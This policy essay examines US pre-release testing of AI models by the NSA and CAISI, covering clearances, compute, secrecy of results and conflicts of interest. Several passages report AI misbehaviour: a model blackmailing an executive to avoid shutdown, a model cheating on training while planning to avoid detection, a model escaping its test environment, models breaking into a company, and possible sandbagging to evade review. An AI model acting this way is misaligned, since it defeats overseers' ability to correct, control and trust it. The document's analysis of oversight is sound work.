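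The number of reviews a recruit would miss during the eight-month wait depends on how often companies release models. If three developers each released a covered model every three months, the recruit would miss about eight reviews. If they released models less often, the recruit would miss fewer.

Contractors' clearances are an imperfect guide to those of the NSA's own recruits, and the official figures measure different things. The table compares four of these figures with the 30-day window.

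| What the figure measures | Days | 30-day windows | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Top-secret clearance for contractors, average of all cases | 243 | 8.1 | ClearanceJobs |
| Secret clearance for contractors, average of all cases | 197 | 6.6 | ClearanceJobs |
| Top-secret clearance across government, fastest 90% of cases | 205 | 6.8 | Jones |
| Accepting someone already vetted, within the Department of War | up to 2 | under 0.1 | Performance Accountability Council |

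The government-wide figure comes from official charts that Jones compared in *DCSA Processing Times*. It leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which can raise an average a lot. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 60 days for the investigation stage of high-risk cases, again for the fastest 90%, while the average for all contractors seeking a top-secret clearance is 97 days. These two figures describe different groups, but as an illustration, if they described the same one, the slowest tenth would have to average (97 − 0.9 × 60) ÷ 0.1 = 430 days. An AI researcher with foreign relatives and co-authors in several countries could easily be among the slow cases.

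Older figures are even less reliable. The GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found errors in 86% of the timeliness data it checked from seven agencies, and a third of the figures were off by at least 20%. Much of what the government told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. The GAO did not examine the NSA, and several intelligence agencies investigate their own staff. In 2023 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found that several of the seven intelligence organisations it reviewed did not record or report their clearance times accurately. Outsiders therefore can't say how long an NSA recruit waits for a clearance.

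Since the delays of 2024, the investigation stage of background checks has fallen from 157 days to 60 for the fastest 90% of high-risk cases. Officials are also using AI for small decisions that a person then reviews (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But the number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the quarter that ended in June. For top-secret contractors, the decision after the investigation now takes longer than the investigation, so faster investigations would remove only part of the delay.

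Recruits can often start other work before their vetting is complete. The council estimates that about 80% of people being vetted can begin on a preliminary decision, though only about half of the agencies supplied data. New employees could build scaffolds and practise on unclassified tasks, but a preliminary decision does not by itself give them access to a top-secret benchmark.

The most encouraging figure for test teams is the wait of up to two days for people who have already passed vetting. An agency that needs a specialist to test a model next month can borrow someone with a clearance from elsewhere in the Department of War, if another team is willing to lend one. It can't bring in a machine-learning researcher from a company in time unless it starts the clearance long before it needs the person.

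### What the testing costs

Running a model through a test can be cheap. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run in the UK AISI's December test cost $168, so the 59 attempts in the earlier example would cost about $10,000 at that rate. Building the test took five months of work by skilled people, which probably cost far more. A classified test adds another large expense because the agency needs its own secure computers that can run the model.

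In May 2026 the CIA, the NSA and other American agencies on classified networks had trouble testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a *New York Times* report reprinted in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. These versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require a lot of electricity and liquid cooling. Most of the agencies' classified computing runs in special data centres that Amazon keeps separate from its ordinary ones and could not upgrade quickly.

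According to unnamed current and former officials, the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy chips, though Congress still had to approve it, and was redirecting $800 million to get computing power sooner. A White House spokesman criticized the reporting as selectively sourced but declined to discuss the shortage and gave no other figures.

The agencies want the chips mainly to use AI in their own work, such as searching intercepted communications for something an analyst missed, so the $9 billion is not a testing budget. Testers would have to share the computers, and a classified evaluation that needs hundreds of runs could have to wait behind urgent intelligence work. That is a serious problem when the testers have only 30 days.

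The shortage affected some models more than others. Anthropic's Mythos could run on the previous generation of chips. The NSA also had no agreement with OpenAI in May, because the company's Pentagon contract did not cover the agency. The NSA could therefore gain experience with Anthropic's models much sooner than with OpenAI's, and elicitation depends heavily on experience.

Staff can practise on public models without classified computers. Defense One reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers in August through a government-approved service. More practice would improve staff's skills, but they would still have to wait for secure computers to work on secret tasks.

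Executive Order 14409 provided no new money, so the work depends on funding from Congress. The Brennan Center pointed out that the order does not explain how the NSA or CISA will find staff for the tests. The NSA can move money and people from other work more easily than CISA because it is much larger and had smaller cuts, but managers may resist losing their staff.

### Is the NSA the only agency that could do it?

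VandeHei claims that only the NSA could red-team top models, citing the tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, and the secret tools they use. He gives no source for the claim and doesn't say how many of them work on AI models.

The NSA has advantages that no civilian body can match soon. If it moved 1% of a workforce of 39,000 to model testing, it would have 390 testers, nearly four times the UK AISI's technical staff. Many would already have the clearances that a company recruit waits months for. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, says the agency has used AI in various forms for decades, so some of its staff must know machine learning well. It is also getting practice with current models. Defense One, drawing on *New York Times* reporting, wrote that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of military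 networks.

Those advantages show that the NSA could build a strong team, but not that it already has one. Someone who has spent ten years training software to recognise speech would still have to learn how to test a hacking agent, though they could learn faster than most people. In May, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the NSA, listed talent among the things the intelligence agencies needed, along with chips, models and systems. He was calling for more resources, so he had reason to stress what was missing, but he also knew the agency's technical staff far better than most outsiders do.

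CAISI's record of more than 40 evaluations is evidence against the claim that only one government agency can test top models. However, the number doesn't measure the quality of those evaluations, and CAISI could borrow specialists from other agencies, including the NSA.

VandeHei's claim is most convincing for codebreaking and plausible for advanced hacking tests on classified networks. There is no public sign that the NSA is ahead of CAISI, the UK AISI or the AI companies at elicitation or at detecting models that behave differently when tested.

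## What is lost when test results are secret?

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on tested models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the *Journal*'s account, which named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would still test models and work with other agencies. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, and the White House spokeswoman it quoted neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

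CAISI's earlier reports all covered Chinese models that anyone could download: DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking that November and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found it the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. A wish to hide what unreleased American models can do would not explain a pause on such reports, although the reports do give readers some idea of the American lead.

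Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (Budd 2026). He praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and wanted the agency to work alongside CAISI. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He argued that public findings help other researchers and companies build better tests, and that CAISI's report on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe software. Businesses could not have used that report to choose a model if it had been classified.

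### Has CAISI started publishing again?

On 23 July, less than a month after Budd's letter, CAISI and the UK AISI published a new joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to make it available to download. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives scores, describes the test conditions and lists ways the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. The text names the Chinese models but refers to the American ones only as a group, with their scores averaged.

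Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary in August why officials had blocked CAISI's reports. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models reportedly no longer covered censorship and propaganda. The administration had told CAISI in its own AI plan to study these subjects and publish the results where appropriate. Such findings would not help a hacker, so fear of misuse is a poor explanation for leaving them out.

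On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. In the story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said the centre's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials there would alter or mute the findings. Others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more influence and money.

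The centre has continued to publish methods, and it published at least one set of results on a Chinese model, but none of these documents is an evaluation of a new American model. In October, Scale AI released a benchmark for chemistry risks that it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps people do things.

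Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Congress has not written the centre's responsibilities into law, so officials can start or stop its publications as they like.

### Four things a government can keep secret

Suppose NSA testers give a new model 100 hacking tasks, with a pass mark of 60, and the model solves 62. The government could keep secret the tasks, the pass mark, the score, or the fact that it tested the model at all.

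Secrecy does the most good for the least harm when it covers the test tasks. It limits contamination and avoids disclosing any unpublished software flaws the tasks contain. Even Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Outside researchers cannot spot a broken task if it is secret, but they can still catch some mistakes if the testers describe the test conditions. For instance, the UK AISI disclosed that a router in its hardest test was misconfigured, so readers could allow for this without seeing the network.

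Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder to game. A developer that knew the threshold was 60 could train its model to score 59 in tests but perform better in use. But secrecy also makes it harder for honest developers to plan. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned its clients that they might not know in advance whether a model would qualify, and that the public would get no chance to comment on the criteria.

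Keeping the threshold secret also makes mistakes harder to challenge. With 100 independent tasks, a score of 62% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the same model could easily score 58% on another set of similar difficulty. If the threshold fell between those scores, a developer that knew the threshold and its model's score would have good reason to ask for a second test. A developer told only that its model is "covered" can't know that the result was close.

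Outsiders also can't tell a secret threshold from a vague one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the August framework does not clearly define the state-of-the-art abilities or the national security risks that bring a model under it. The classified benchmark may be more precise. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, said nobody fully understood what would get a model into trouble.

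### Who needs the results?

The developer's engineers need both the score and an explanation of it to fix the model. Hickok points out that staff without security clearances may not learn how their own model did. Suppose most of the 62 solved tasks involved one kind of industrial controller. Engineers who knew this could train the model to refuse such requests and check whether the refusals held. If they were told only that the model is too good at hacking, they might block a lot of harmless work and still miss the problem. A large company can have a few employees cleared, but they can't pass classified details to the rest of the team.

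Organizations that might be attacked need to know what attackers' tools can now do. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 completed the attack on The Last Ones, the UK AISI's weakly defended test network, in one of ten attempts. A hospital with a similar network can learn from this that a free, downloadable model could sometimes attack its network the same way if someone gave the model initial access, which is a good reason to upgrade sooner. If the result had been classified, almost none of the people who run such networks would have seen it.

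Outside researchers can use published figures to check an evaluation's conclusions. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at a 32-step attack, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best models in earlier tests succeeded six or seven times out of ten. From those counts alone, a reader could conclude only that Kimi K3 was probably worse than the model with six successes. The case is stronger because Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. If NIST had published only its conclusion that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the leading models, outside researchers could not have weighed this evidence.

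Outsiders also find problems that official testers have not reported. Khanna cited a researcher who found in August that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. The joint assessment doesn't mention an escape. Researchers could look for one because they could get the model themselves, which they can't do with an unreleased American model.

### When nobody knows that a review took place

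Keeping a review secret before a model's launch protects the developer's plans from competitors, and its reputation if the review finds little. Both reasons are weaker once the model is on sale. Some companies disclose the reviews themselves. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google announced in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

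People who would want to object to a decision lose the most from secrecy. When the Commerce Department acted against two Anthropic models in June, customers noticed because the service stopped. If officials instead persuade a company to delay a model that the public has not heard of, customers cannot complain, competitors cannot tell whether officials treated everyone alike, and courts have no decision to review.

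Members of Congress are in a better position because the government can brief them on classified matters, but they have to know what to ask about. Budd and Khanna, from different parties, both had to rely on newspaper reports to ask about an order given to a civilian office. Even after a classified briefing, a member can't repeat the details in a public hearing or ask an outside expert whether the tests were any good.

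### The case against the order

Hickok's main complaint is about oversight. The order does not require unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the GAO. She adds that it offers no way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. She argues that regulators of medicines and cars, by contrast, publish their criteria and keep records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine.

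She is right that the order creates none of these safeguards, but it leaves existing ones in place. Congressional committees can still demand briefings and ask the GAO to investigate. The Freedom of Information Act still applies to federal agencies, although they can withhold classified material. It is unclear how much information these powers can get from a reluctant government.

The records law has produced very little so far. Protect Democracy, a nonpartisan campaign group, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group sought the programme's rules, the participants' names and the criteria for giving them early access to models, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. The White House science office then released 132 pages, but officials had blacked out almost everything of interest, according to *Secret US AI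 evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, describes the official list of those records in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It reports that the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited several exemptions, including national security, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Yet in August an unnamed White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified all or part of it since, or the remark may have been careless. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions.

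The list describes 28 emails and letters, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to "a covered model". So by September officials were treating at least one model as covered, though the government had not announced any such decision. The list does not name the model or show that it went through the full NSA benchmark.

Critics of the secrecy include both supporters of light AI regulation and people who want more of it. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen groups had signed a letter asking for the framework's release, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which signed the letter and generally favours light regulation, called the process a de facto licensing regime.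 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wants more regulation, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

The White House left many developers of open models out of its August briefing, and Nolan reports that some of these smaller companies fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. If a bank's compliance department asks for a "reviewed" model, a company outside the framework can't show that its own would have passed, because it doesn't know what passing requires. Foreign governments face a similar problem. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether any of them could become trusted partners.

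Independent evaluators who don't know what the government has tested may repeat its work or wrongly assume that it has covered a danger. For example, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July during internal testing, and Protect Democracy pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether the government's review looks for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI and two independent evaluators published detailed accounts of the break-in within about six weeks.

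Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still changing, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. The second reason is weak because governments often publish drafts, as CAISSI did with its testing guidance in November. The national security reason is much stronger for the benchmark than for the rules around it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a critic of the framework, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Knowing how long a review can last or how a developer can appeal seems unlikely to help a foreign hacker.

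### The case for keeping results secret

A better argument for keeping some results secret is that publishing them can help criminals. The Kimi K3 assessment reported that the model was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the best downloadable model for that purpose, and that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. A criminal looking for a free tool could use these findings to choose Kimi K3.

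The report was useful to the model's developer too. In one of its tests, ExploitBench, models try to turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The leading models achieved it in 20 on average. The developer could have run this public benchmark on its own model, but it could not easily have learned what American models can do with their safeguards switched off.

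Secrecy matters most when a result points to a weakness that people can't fix quickly. If testers report that a model can break into a certain make of water-pumping equipment, attackers learn where to look, and replacing the equipment may take years. Even from a vague report, other researchers can learn that the search is worthwhile. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods when they disclosed weaknesses in encryption in December, but rivals still learned that there were weaknesses to find.

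Developers might also refuse to share a version of a model without safeguards if they expected embarrassing results to become public. British experience suggests this risk is manageable. The UK AISI has published unflattering results about the safety of several companies' models, and the companies have kept giving it access, though it probably helps that the institute keeps some findings private.

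Keeping American test results secret also achieves less when Britain publishes its own. A rival government can read the UK AISI's report to learn how well GPT-6.2 Astra attacks a company network. If the United States hid the results of a similar test, American hospitals and researchers couldn't use them, and little would be hidden from China. Secrecy is more useful when the test uses something the British did not publish, such as a real classified network or intelligence about a particular hacking group.

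### Publishing part of the information

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests using a public screen to decide which models need a review, then testing those models in secret. Export controls have long worked this way. The government publishes the encryption key length or chip performance that brings a product under the rules, so companies can tell whether their products are covered, but it keeps its assessment methods classified.

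AI has no equally good measure. An earlier US federal rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the computing used to train a model, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. A developer can calculate this figure before training starts. But De Mooy warns that better methods reduce the computing a developer needs, and that extra training afterwards can add abilities cheaply. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability. In two years, a model just as dangerous as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, well below the American threshold.

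A public test of hacking ability would measure the actual risk more closely, but a single test can miss a lot. For example, a rule requiring a review of any model able to run its own code on an ExploitBench target would cover the leading American models but not Kimi K3, which took over an entire simulated network in one of its ten attempts. A screen would need several tests of different skills, and officials would have to update it often.

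Developers could also game a public screen. If its tasks leak into training data, scores go up and some models get a review they don't need, which takes time but is fairly safe. It is more dangerous if a developer trains its model to do badly, because the model could then avoid review. The government could discourage this by running its secret tests on a few models that score below the threshold for review, including models already on sale, and looking for large differences between the public and secret scores.

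De Mooy also wants yearly unclassified figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Congress would get unclassified summaries, and the public would hear promptly when a review led to restrictions. The yearly figures would help show whether the administration rejected "several" models, as VandeHei reported. With perhaps three companies in the programme, readers could often guess which model a figure referred to. That might embarrass the company, but it would rarely endanger national security, and the government could delay publication until the model was on sale.

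Such summaries would let the public see what the government decided but not whether the tests were sound. A count of reviews would not reveal a misconfigured server or a badly written task. An independent reviewer with a security clearance would still have to inspect the tests.

Publishing results while keeping some tasks private would give outsiders more information. CAISI and the UK AISI did this with Kimi K3, using both private tests and a public benchmark that anyone can repeat. NIST is trying something similar with a new platform that will grade models on "exclusive data" (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), presumably data that developers have not seen. Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs an AI company, goes further in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) and argues for safety benchmarks that are public and interpretable. Fully public tests are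 easier to check, but contamination makes them outdated faster, so testers need both public and private tests.

If a result would help attackers, testers can delay publishing it while the developer and the owners of vulnerable systems make repairs. But the delay can't be long, because downloadable models may catch up in four to seven months, by the UK AISI's estimate. If testers hold back a result for 90 days after a model's release, defenders may have only a month to act on it. Holding it back for a year would leave them without the warning when they most needed it.

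De Mooy proposes that developers get written reasons for each decision, with only narrow cuts for national security, and be able to appeal to a different part of the government. In the example above, the company could learn that its model scored 62 against a pass mark of 60, and ask for a second test, without seeing any of the tasks. It would then know roughly where the mark was and could aim just below it next time, so officials would have to change the tasks regularly, and perhaps the mark too. Some of the reasons would still be classified. OpenAI or Google can send an employee with a security clearance to read them in a secure room, but a small company may not have one.

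## Can an agency that also spies and hacks be a fair tester?

Secret results are easier to accept from a tester who has nothing to gain from them. The NSA and GCHQ defend some computer networks and break into others, so they can gain from what a test finds. Suppose NSA staff discover that an unreleased model can take over a brand of router that American hospitals and a foreign army both use. Staff who defend networks would want the router's maker to fix the weakness and the AI company to train its model to refuse such requests. Staff who break into networks might want to leave the weakness unfixed and get a copy of the model.

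This conflict would not necessarily make the NSA a lenient tester. The cryptographer Matthew Green has argued that technology companies could use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Governments that rely on hacking tools to get into suspects' phones would then have fewer flaws to exploit, according to *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026). An agency worried about this would have a reason to exaggerate the danger of flaw-finding models, to keep them away from software companies. An agency that wanted a model for its own hackers would not want the developer to weaken it. With either motive, the agency would prefer a powerful model that few others have.

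The same motives could affect who gets a model early, because under Executive Order 14409 the government helps the developer choose trusted partners. Giving a phone maker early access would help protect the public, but it could hurt an agency that relies on breaking into that company's phones. There is no public evidence that the NSA has distorted a result or kept a company off the list for this reason. But outsiders would struggle to detect it while the threshold, the scores and the partners' names are secret.

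### Access for testing and access for use

Testers and operational users may both ask the developer for the newest version of a model, without safeguards, on the agency's own hardware. The difference is in what staff may do with the model once they have it. Testers need it for a limited time, to answer set questions and report to someone who can act on the answers, while operational users need it indefinitely, point it at real targets and tell as few people as possible.

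The order's text in the Federal Register makes pre-release access subject to "appropriate" requirements on use, confidentiality and nondisclosure, but does not define them. A strict rule on use might allow staff to run only the benchmark and make them delete the model after 30 days, while a loose one might let them use the model to search for weaknesses in a foreign ministry's email system and count that as a realistic test. Any such rule is presumably in the framework that the government has withheld.

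The NSA has not publicly distinguished between access to models for testing and access for its own use. When Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models, it had orders both to develop the tests and to give its staff the best models. Defense One reported that Kosiba said the agency would "take advantage of" this access, and that he said it was interested because of what the newer models can do, which could be a reason to want them for either testing or hacking.

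The reported uses of Anthropic's Mythos mix the two kinds even more. According to Defense One, officials told the *New York Times* that the NSA was using the model to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well it could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The first use is defensive. The second would measure what the model can do, but it could also produce a list of ways into foreign networks, which a spy agency would probably keep. The officials did not make clear whether the model interacted with the real networks or only worked from information the NSA already had.

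A test on foreign networks might be very realistic, since the NSA has studied them for years. But it would not help Anthropic much, because the agency could hardly explain the result without revealing what it knows about the networks.

### The June cut-off and the Pentagon's dispute

Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the June export restrictions on Anthropic. They had been using it to find software weaknesses, according to San Diego Sun's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, which reprints Russian state broadcaster RT's summary of *New York Times* reporting.

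A tester that also depends on the product has a reason to soften a bad result. If the NSA reports that a model is too dangerous, another part of the government may take it off the market, and the agency's own staff may lose access to it. But the June episode is also evidence that the NSA doesn't always get its way, because the administration imposed the restrictions even though they deprived the agency of a tool it valued. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether the NSA argued against the restrictions.

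The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which was in a legal fight with Anthropic. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out its technology within six months, and Anthropic sued, calling the measures unlawful retaliation. Hickok quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's boast that his department had kicked the company out "forever". The NSA nevertheless obtained exemptions and was still using Mythos in August.

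From June, the director of the NSA had to judge models from a company that was suing the government over his own department's actions. He may have judged them fairly. But if he labelled an Anthropic model dangerous, the company could suspect a grudge, and if he cleared it, competitors could suspect that the agency wanted to keep using a tool it liked. An evaluator with no contracts or lawsuits would avoid both suspicions.

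The dispute also makes it riskier for a developer to hand over a version without safeguards. If a testing agreement did not repeat the limits in the company's sales contracts, agency staff could use the test copy for work the company had refused to support.

### How governments decide whether to keep a software flaw

Governments have dealt with a similar conflict for years. Their hackers look for zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. An agency that finds one can tell the maker, who can then fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to spy. GCHQ acknowledged in 2018 that it does not disclose every flaw it finds. Rob Joyce, then the US government's cybersecurity coordinator, argued in a 2017 White House article that the government needed to keep some flaws secret to use against highly capable adversaries who might otherwise go unnoticed.

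An equities process is the procedure for making this choice. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the American version, which starts from a presumption that the government will disclose a flaw unless it has a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. The agency that learns of a flaw submits it, with a recommendation, to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, and any with a stake in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, specialists from each side try to reach an agreement. If they can't, a board drawn from intelligence and civilian departments votes, and an agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council. When the government decides to disclose a flaw, it aims to tell the maker within seven business days. Once a year, the board reviews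 the flaws the government has kept secret.

In Britain, a technical panel of experts from the intelligence agencies considers the flaw first. An Equity Board considers it next. The board can include people from other departments, and an NCSC official usually chairs it. Above the board, an oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive checks that the process is working and can take difficult cases, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. The commissioner's office (IPCO) is the watchdog for the use of surveillance powers. In exceptional cases the chief executive can pass the decision to GCHQ's director and then the Foreign Secretary.

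British officials can keep a flaw secret only if they find "a clear and overriding national security benefit", according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. They consider whether there is another way to reduce the risk, how useful the flaw would be for intelligence, and how much harm it could do to Britain and its allies. They review each decision within twelve months, as ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reported in 2018.

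The main difference is that the defensive side of the agency leads the British process, while the NSA leads the American one, as SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* pointed out. But more departments take part in the American process. *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a statement from the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, complained that the British decision-makers seemed to come almost exclusively from the intelligence community.

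IPCO's inspectors visited GCHQ twice in 2019 and saw careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws. But they questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time, as IPCO noted in its report on that year. A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose each secret flaw has a 2% chance a year of someone else finding it, independently of the others. If an agency keeps 20 flaws, the chance that someone finds at least one of them within a year is

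1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

With 200 flaws it is about 98%. Officials could have good reasons for keeping each flaw and still leave the public exposed to a serious attack. Tools that exploit these flaws can also be stolen. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue, a tool that the NSA had built around a flaw in Windows. Criminals then used it in the WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service an estimated £92 million.

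AI models probably increase the chance that someone else will find a flaw an agency is keeping secret, since anyone with a capable model can look for it. That weakens the case for secrecy, because the agency can expect to use each flaw for less time while the public faces more danger.

### Do these procedures cover what testers learn?

The American policy applies when the government learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known. The NSA should therefore submit such a flaw in a common web browser even if a model found it during one of the agency's tests. The policy of Canada's signals agency, CSE, is worded more broadly and covers flaws discovered through its own research "or otherwise obtained".

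Some flaws can bypass the equities process, however. The NSA and GCHQ each exempt flaws the other has shared, according to SecurityWeek, so neither considers disclosing those. If the NSA also exempted flaws covered by its nondisclosure agreements with AI companies, many of the flaws that models find could escape review. Executive Order 14409 requires nondisclosure rules but does not mention the equities process.

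The order also does not mention it when setting up the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, now called Gold Eagle. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that officials had overstated what the programme could do, but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first. The NSA advises on the clearinghouse, so a company that reports a flaw may wonder whether the agency's hackers can use the flaw before a repair is ready. The order instructs the clearinghouse to coordinate repairs, but the published text does not forbid such use.

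The number of flaws is another difficulty. Mythos reportedly found more than 10,000. A board that spent 15 minutes on each would need 2,500 hours, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, argue that the coming surge in AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the American process.

Testers also learn things that are not software flaws in the usual sense, such as a phrase that makes a model ignore its safeguards. The NSA could report the phrase to the developer, or keep it to manipulate AI agents that a foreign government uses. It is debatable whether such a phrase is a vulnerability under the policy.

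The equities process doesn't seem to cover knowledge of what a model can do. Suppose testers discover that a model is very good at impersonating Iranian officials in writing. Both the developer and the agency's own operators would want to know, but the process doesn't require anyone to weigh those interests. The order leaves it to officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Biden's requirement to send safety results to the civilian institute was the closest thing to a disclosure rule, and it no longer applies.

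### What developers risk

The Congressional Research Service noted that companies that take part may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own red-teaming. A tester can have good reasons to ask, for instance to judge whether the training data included the test tasks. But a buyer could use the same answers in negotiations. If the NSA knows that one company's model is weaker than a competitor's at analysing code, it can push for a lower price, or ask the competitor for the features it wants.

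The order requires protection for developers' secrets but states that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. A developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law.

A developer could also lose customers abroad. Hickok argues that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them, and that few foreign businesses will want to depend heavily on models that someone can switch off overnight. The order does not make the NSA certify anything, but customers may not notice the distinction. A European ministry might ask whether the NSA knows a way around the model's safeguards, or asked for changes before release. Its suspicion would have some basis, given the agency's past involvement with the DES cipher and with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator. Even if the suspicion were wrong, the developer would have no easy way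 to prove that.

A company risks losing business by refusing a test when the tester is also a large customer. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as "voluntary in form" but points to the substantial official machinery behind it. Trump's June memorandum on national security, NSPM-11, also encourages agencies to buy from several suppliers. That protects the government from dependence on one company, but it also gives agencies other suppliers to turn to if a company refuses. The NSA has not publicly threatened to take contracts away from companies that refuse, but a company might cooperate without a threat.

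### Which risks might security staff leave out?

The agencies' missions also affect which subjects they test. Security staff are likely to be good at testing whether a model can break into networks, and whether outsiders could steal or tamper with it. Section 3 of the order covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". The Congressional Research Service saw this as part of a shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, towards AI security, such as protecting them from attack. A model that is poor at hacking but dangerous in other ways might never become a covered model.

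Deception is one example. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email account. Claude learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most of the 16 leading models that Anthropic tested in similar situations showed some tendency to blackmail.

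Later, Anthropic's researchers used a tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into words. They found that Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task while internally considering how to avoid detection. Someone who looked only at the model's answers might have missed this, and a test of its hacking ability would not have covered it.

Graves, who studies intelligence at The Citadel, a military college, thinks the agencies need to look for such behaviour for their own sake. The CIA's deputy director said in April that AI "co-workers" would help draft key judgements within a couple of years. Graves suggests that counterintelligence officers should regularly recheck AI models with access to secrets, as they recheck human staff. They could ask whether a model behaves differently in important work, and which reports officials would have to reopen if it proved unreliable.

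Intelligence agencies therefore have a motive to study deception, and they have long experience of people who abuse their access. The NSA and CISA also helped write the October guidance on AI agents that take actions their users didn't intend. But intelligence agencies will mainly want to know whether a model misleads their own analysts. They may give less attention to a model that hides something from its developer during training or misleads a patient about a drug. Developers can also examine a model's internal activity much more easily than an agency can.

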